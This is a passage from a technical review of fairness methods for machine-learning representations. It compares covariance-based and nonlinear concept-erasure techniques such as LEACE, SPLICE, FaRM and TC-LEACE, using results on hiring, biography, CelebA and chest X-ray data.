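| Subtraction (Bower and colleagues) | Zero covariance given z | a, and some homogeneous groups | Yes |
| Projection (Bower and colleagues) | Zero covariance given z | Some homogeneous groups | No |
| DCFR | r ⊥ a given z | a, y and z | Yes, as published |
| CFAIR | r ⊥ a given y | a and y | No |
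| CIRCE | r ⊥ a given z | a, z and the prediction target | No |
| FairICP | ŷ ⊥ a given y | a and y | No |
| FairLeap | ŷ ⊥ a given z | a, y and z | No |

A developer cannot use DCFR, CIRCE or FairLeap to condition on z if z is unobserved, as it was in the reoffending experiment. CFAIR and FairICP condition on y instead, but that is a different condition and depends on a trustworthy record of the outcome. Regression within homogeneous groups does not need z or y for most people. It needs only enough comparable people to estimate the effect of a.

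The case for targeting covariance is weaker when z is recorded, takes few values and leaves large strata. The developer can then test conditional parity within each stratum, and a penalty on whole distributions can remove differences in spread or shape that subtraction leaves. Those differences matter most when the decision is a cutoff on a single score. FairLeap suits such decisions well because it then needs the distance between distributions of one number instead of 300.

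Full conditional parity is harder to justify as a target when z is continuous or has many small strata. A developer can train towards it but cannot confirm it without assuming that the distribution of the data changes smoothly with z, and a low penalty may only mean that the adversary was weak. Zero average covariance within strata guarantees much less, but an auditor can check it with two reasonably accurate regressions.

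## How much disparity and protected information remain after linear removal

Zero covariance is easier to reach and check than conditional parity, but its value depends on how much disparity and protected information remain. Experiments have still found unequal decisions based on a cutoff, protected information that a nonlinear probe can recover, and gaps between groups within strata. Most of these experiments removed the overall covariance between r and a rather than the covariance given z, so they test Bower and colleagues' proposal only indirectly.

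### Unequal decisions after a cutoff

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, used covariance to train a single classifier. They wanted to satisfy the "80% rule" of US employment regulators, under which one group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other's. A direct constraint on acceptance rates makes the training problem non-convex and hard to solve. They therefore constrained the covariance between a and the classifier's score, which says how far a person is from the decision boundary and on which side:

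minimise L(θ) subject to |(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) θᵀrᵢ| ≤ c

Here L is the training loss, θ the classifier's weights, ā the average of a, and c the tolerance. Training requires the protected attribute, but later decisions do not. The constraint does not condition on any variable.

On the Adult data and on records of 41,188 bank clients, lowering c brought the groups' acceptance rates closer together, often with a small loss of accuracy. But Zafar and colleagues call the relation between c and the gap in acceptance rates "only empirically observed". Equal acceptance rates do not in general make the covariance approximately zero in a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues write that they do. Suppose half of each group scores −1, and the other half scores 1 in one group and 3 in the other. A cutoff at zero accepts half of each group, but the mean scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero.

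Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a classifier can satisfy the constraint and still treat the groups very differently. One reason is that adding a constant to every score does not change the scores' covariance with a. A developer can therefore change the acceptance rates by moving the cutoff anywhere, without violating the constraint.

They illustrated this with 600 artificial points that have two features, x₁ and x₂. In the protected group, the negative examples lie around (2, −2) and the positive ones in two clusters around (3, −1) and (1, 4). In the other group, the negatives lie around (4.5, −1.5) and the positives around (2.5, 2.5). If the two positive clusters are equally large, the score x₂ − 0.5x₁ has a mean of −1.25 in both groups, so its covariance with group membership is zero. The acceptance rates follow from the normal distributions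 that generated the points:

| Cutoff | Protected group accepted | Other group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 43% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 7% |

The covariance is zero in every row, yet the gap goes from 18 points against the protected group to 16 points in its favour.

Flexible classifiers can also satisfy the constraint without narrowing the gap in acceptance rates. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people, and every score is 1 or −1. The classifier accepts 60 people from one group and 40 from the other, so the mean scores are 0.2 and −0.2. Raising the score of one accepted person in the second group from 1 to 41 makes the means equal without changing any decision. Lohaus and colleagues argue that complex models tend to do something similar, making large changes to a few people's scores. In their tests on the Adult data, tightening the constraint did not change the gap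 in acceptance rates when the model was complex.

They also trained classifiers on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. The classifiers used 38 yes-or-no descriptions of each photograph to predict whether the person was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Classifier | Difference in mean score | Gap in share labelled smiling | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 16% |
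| Linear, covariance constraint | 0.02 | 0.21 | 16% |
| Linear, SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Nonlinear, no constraint | 0.46 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Nonlinear, covariance constraint | 0.02 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Nonlinear, SearchFair | 0.38 | 0.01 | 17% |

For the linear classifier, the constraint removed 96% of the difference in mean scores but only 16% of the gap in decisions. These figures are unconditional. A version that conditions on y = 1, comparing only men and women who were actually smiling, gave nearly the same result, with the gap in decisions falling from 0.26 to 0.22.

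SearchFair, their remedy, minimises

L(f) + λ · R(f) + β · Ω(f)

where f is the classifier's score, R is a convex approximation of the gap between the groups, Ω penalises complexity, and λ and β are weights. R keeps its sign, so raising λ moves the classifier from favouring one group to favouring the other. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap in acceptance rates changes continuously with λ. If it is positive at one value and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a binary search finds that point by measuring the actual gap at each step.

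In the table, SearchFair nearly eliminates the gap in decisions while leaving a large difference in mean scores. But it corrects only one classifier at one cutoff, so a vendor who trains a new predictor has to run the search again, losing the advantage of cleaning a representation once. A small gap also doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. On the Adult data, every method that achieved demographic parity gave almost everyone the same prediction.

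### What nonlinear probes recover

A probe tests a representation rather than a decision. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) applied probes to word embeddings debiased with Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection. Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word male or female by the sign of its gender component in the original embedding, leaving out words such as "mother" that have a gender by definition. They also tested GN-GloVe, which trains an embedding to concentrate gender information in one coordinate that users can then drop.

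| Test | Projection, before | Projection, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the labels of the 1,000 most gendered words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear classifier predicts the labels of 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

This happens because words with similar associations stay close to one another. The cleaned vector for "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the projection mostly hides bias. They worry that a classifier trained on biased CVs could still learn from such words to favour men.

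The projection probably never achieved zero covariance for these labels, so these results do not show that zero covariance fails. The clustering method divides the vectors with a flat boundary, so a linear rule matches 92.5% of the labels after cleaning. The two sets of words therefore almost certainly have different average vectors, and the direction estimated from ten word pairs missed much of what separates them.

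The tests also don't condition on anything. If the kind of work a word describes is a permissible attribute, "nurse" and "receptionist" may properly stay close together, and a probe could guess their gender association from the kind of work alone. A test of conditional parity would have to check whether the vectors reveal more about gender than the kind of work does.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, compared linear and nonlinear removal. The linear method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict a, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. Their own method, FaRM, passes the vectors through a neural network and trains it to maximise

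Σₖ pₖ · R(group k) + R(everyone)

where pₖ is group k's share of the data and R estimates how many bits it takes to encode a set of vectors. Vectors that resemble one another need few bits, so the training spreads each group out until the groups overlap.

Both methods were tested on short online biographies, each labeled with a profession and a binary gender. The language model BERT turned each biography into a vector, and a neural network was then used to predict the gender.

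| Vectors | Gender recovered | Profession predicted | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.6% | 80.9% | 0.171 |
| After INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% | 0.096 |
| After FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% | 0.079 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.9% of the time, so FaRM removed nearly all the gender information this probe could find. It also removed much of the information about professions, which correlate with gender. Neither method conditions on profession when it removes gender, but the last column shows the gap in how often the classifier correctly labels men and women in the same profession. That gap was still 0.079 even though the probe's accuracy was close to that of guessing. With FastText vectors instead, the gap fell to 0.006, and profession predictions worsened about as much.

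The 94.9% after INLP overstates how much can be recovered from purely nonlinear information, because INLP does not always remove all the linear information. FaRM does not guarantee complete removal either, because R depends only on averages of products of components. A representation can therefore score perfectly even when the groups differ in higher moments.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that race or gender could still be recovered after applying the best earlier methods, including FaRM. The most accurate of several nonlinear probes scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above when it had not. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to minimise a kernel measure of dependence on the protected attribute *a* while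 preserving other information. It reduced the probes' accuracy to chance on all three datasets. Obliviator aims for full independence, without conditioning on any other variable.

How much erasing gender impaired profession prediction depended on the model. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and with profession labels available during removal, Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss in predicting professions. The loss was larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession.

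Akbari and colleagues attribute the worse trade-off in skewed samples to biased estimates of dependence. That can only be part of the explanation, because full independence limits accuracy whenever the groups' outcomes differ, so the skew alone would worsen the trade-off. In one test, they made 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones African-American English. In a balanced population with that skew, no predictor that is independent of dialect can be right more than 70% of the time.

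One probe's failure to recover the attribute is also weak evidence that stronger probes would fail. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete removal. It proposes a representation that is independent of a and that, together with a, allows a decoder to reconstruct the original. *LEACE*, however, conjectures that no tractable edit can block every nonlinear probe and preserve the rest of the representation unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. It notes that a representation could, in principle, contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no practical probe could read and no practical edit could find.

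### Gaps within strata after unconditional removal

*LEACE* gives a formula that makes the overall covariance exactly zero on the data used to fit it:

r′ = r − W⁺PW(r − E[r])

The whitening matrix W transforms r so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened representation covaries with a, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. This edit changes r the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear edits that achieve zero covariance with a.

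With two groups, the formula becomes easier to read. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of r, assumed invertible, and let c be the vector of covariances between r and a. Then:

r′ = r − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(r − E[r])] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The numerator cᵀΣ⁻¹(r − E[r]) is the best linear guess of a from r, minus its average. The edit therefore resembles Bower and colleagues' subtraction, but it uses a rescaled guess instead of the attribute itself, so a developer does not need to know the attribute for new people. However, c is computed from the whole population instead of homogeneous groups, so the edit does not condition on anything.

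The paper tested the edit on BERT vectors for the same kind of biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. To measure fairness, the paper took the difference between women's and men's true positive rates in each profession y, and combined the differences as a root mean square:

gap = √( (1/k) Σ_y (TPR_women,y − TPR_men,y)² )

where k is the number of professions.

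| | Profession predicted | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After the edit | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After the edit, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors undid about two-thirds of the improvement. The paper does not explain why, but a refitted classifier can put weight on components that the old one did not use, and some of those may differ between men and women in the same profession. The refitted figure, 0.158, is more relevant for a representation meant for many vendors, because each vendor will train a new classifier.

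The edit cannot guarantee a small gap, because the gap is measured within each profession. By the law of total covariance, an overall covariance of zero with gender means only that the within-profession and between-profession parts sum to zero. For example, nurses receive high scores for "nurse" and most of them are women, so the between-profession part is positive for that score. The within-profession part must then be negative, so women tend to score lower on "nurse" than men in the same profession. Even if these averages were equal, true positive rates could differ, because they depend on which profession receives the highest score.

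#### Why zero overall and zero conditional covariance conflict

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let y be a yes-or-no task label, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of group a = 1 among people with y = 1 and y = 0. If the overall covariance between r′ and a is zero, then:

E[Cov(r′, a | y)] = −(ρ₁ − ρ₀) · Cov(r′, y)

If the label and the attribute are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is nonzero, and a representation that still helps a linear predictor of y must covary with a in at least one stratum. The more linear signal about y an edit keeps, the larger the average covariance it must leave within strata.

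The effect can be large. In the licence example, with the licence as y, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is −0.6 and the score's covariance with the licence is 0.25. If a score keeps this covariance but has zero overall covariance with a, its covariance with a within strata must average 0.15. This corresponds to an average gap of 0.94 in favour of group a = 1, almost as large as the score difference of 1 between people with and without a licence.

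Because the original score satisfied conditional parity, an edit that removes its overall covariance with a must also remove every linear trace of the licence. Unconditional removal can therefore destroy the information that z permits, even when the representation is already fair given z.

The conflict remains even when the representation is fully independent of a. He and colleagues prove that if y and a are associated, a representation that is independent of a and carries any information about y must depend on a once we condition on y. This conditional dependence can also arise when y and a are not associated. In the earlier coin-toss example, r′ records only whether two independent tosses y and a match, so anyone who knows r′ and y can work out a.

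#### Preserving the covariance with the target

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to make removal less destructive. They motivate their method, SPLICE, with a classifier that screens CVs, since removing gender from a CV can also remove information about professions. SPLICE chooses the smallest edit matrix change that satisfies two conditions:

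Cov(r′, a) = 0 and Cov(r′, y) = Cov(r, y)

Neither condition holds any variable fixed. He and colleagues' identity implies that SPLICE must leave covariance within strata whenever y and a are associated. If r already satisfies conditional parity given a binary y that is associated with a, the two conditions contradict each other, so no edit can satisfy both.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if the vendor refits a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The two edits delete the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what is left, and an unregularised classifier can undo that difference. SPLICE can help when the vendor uses regularisation or keeps the old classifier.

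Their test closest to hiring used biographies and a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise professors. They varied how strongly being a professor was associated with being male in the training data, and tested on data with no association. As the association grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both overall accuracy and the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession. The second measure is computed within strata, although the edit does not condition on them.

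They also edited Llama language models without retraining them, aiming to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" rather than "she".

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
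| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

A value of 1 would mean no effect, so both edits removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual association than LEACE, but it strengthened that association in one model and weakened it in the other. Preserving a covariance in the representation therefore does not preserve the model's behaviour. The regression behind these figures adjusts each score linearly for the other, which is the experiment's closest approximation to conditioning.

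Activation steering, a common way of controlling generative models, is based on the same condition. A developer computes the difference between a model's average internal activations with and without a concept, such as toxicity, and can remove the concept by deleting the direction of that difference. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, for activations with mean zero and uncorrelated components of equal variance. This steering does not condition on anything, so it too can leave the concept detectable within strata.

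#### Removing covariance within each stratum

He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which applies the LEACE formula to a different target. For a yes-or-no label, it replaces a with two variables, one for each stratum w:

T_w = 1[y = w] · (a − ρ_w)

T_w is a person's attribute minus the stratum average inside its stratum, and zero outside it. Removing all covariance with T₀ and T₁ makes Cov(r′, a | y) zero in both strata of the fitting data, which is conditional uncorrelatedness with y as z. Fitting the edit requires both labels, but it can then be applied to new people without them. For a two-valued attribute, the edit deletes up to one direction per stratum, so it could remove a large part of the representation if z has many values.

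They tested both edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

Given one image with a tube and one without, ranking them by diagnosis alone and splitting ties evenly therefore gives the right order 89% of the time. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. An auditor who didn't condition on diagnosis might miss this and conclude that the edited vectors reveal nothing extra, because an attacker with only those vectors did worse than 89% overall. On 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, information within strata also survived LEACE in all four image models tested. The gap between audits with and without conditioning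 grew with the association between task and attribute.

LEACE also made the vectors less useful. Suppose, in an idealised model with normally distributed scores, that a linear score ranks the image with a collapsed lung above the one without in 90% of pairs where both patients have a tube or neither does. He and colleagues' formula predicts that LEACE would reduce the share ranked correctly from 90% to 62% for pairs in which one patient has both a collapsed lung and a tube and the other has neither. Such pairs make up 39% of all comparisons between images with and without a collapsed lung in these data.

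TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost on the X-rays. Within each diagnosis, the information it left about tubes was within a preset margin of what LEACE left, so the experiment shows a gain in usefulness but not in concealment. The attackers included neural networks and were run on new images, whereas the guarantee covers only linear predictors on the fitting data.

An audit of the whole population alone can miss what remains in either case. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports two stricter checks: separate linear probes within each task class and a nonlinear probe on the whole dataset.

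### Is linear removal enough for linear predictors?

A defender of linear removal can reply that many of these failures involve tools that later users may never apply. If vendors train only linear models, it does not matter what a neural network could recover. *LEACE* offers some support for the view that linear removal may also be useful against neural networks, because research suggests that they represent many features along linear directions.

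The reply answers the results of nonlinear probes, provided that vendors use only linear models, but even logistic regression is not fully linear. It computes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function to turn it into a probability, so two groups with the same average sum can have different average probabilities. *LEACE* also warns that if a vendor feeds the probabilities from a multiclass logistic regression into another classifier, the combination can recover the attribute that the edit removed.

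Using a linear classifier does not eliminate disparities in decisions made by applying a cutoff to scores. On CelebA, the linear classifier had almost equal mean scores for men and women, but the gap in its decisions was still 21 percentage points. Nor does using a linear classifier eliminate disparities within strata after unconditional removal. The logistic regression refitted to the biographies in the LEACE paper had a gap in true positive rates of 0.158.

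Linear removal is enough for a narrower purpose, such as equalising the groups' average price when an insurer computes prices as a weighted sum. Even then, equalising the groups' averages among drivers with the same risk requires zero covariance at each level of risk.
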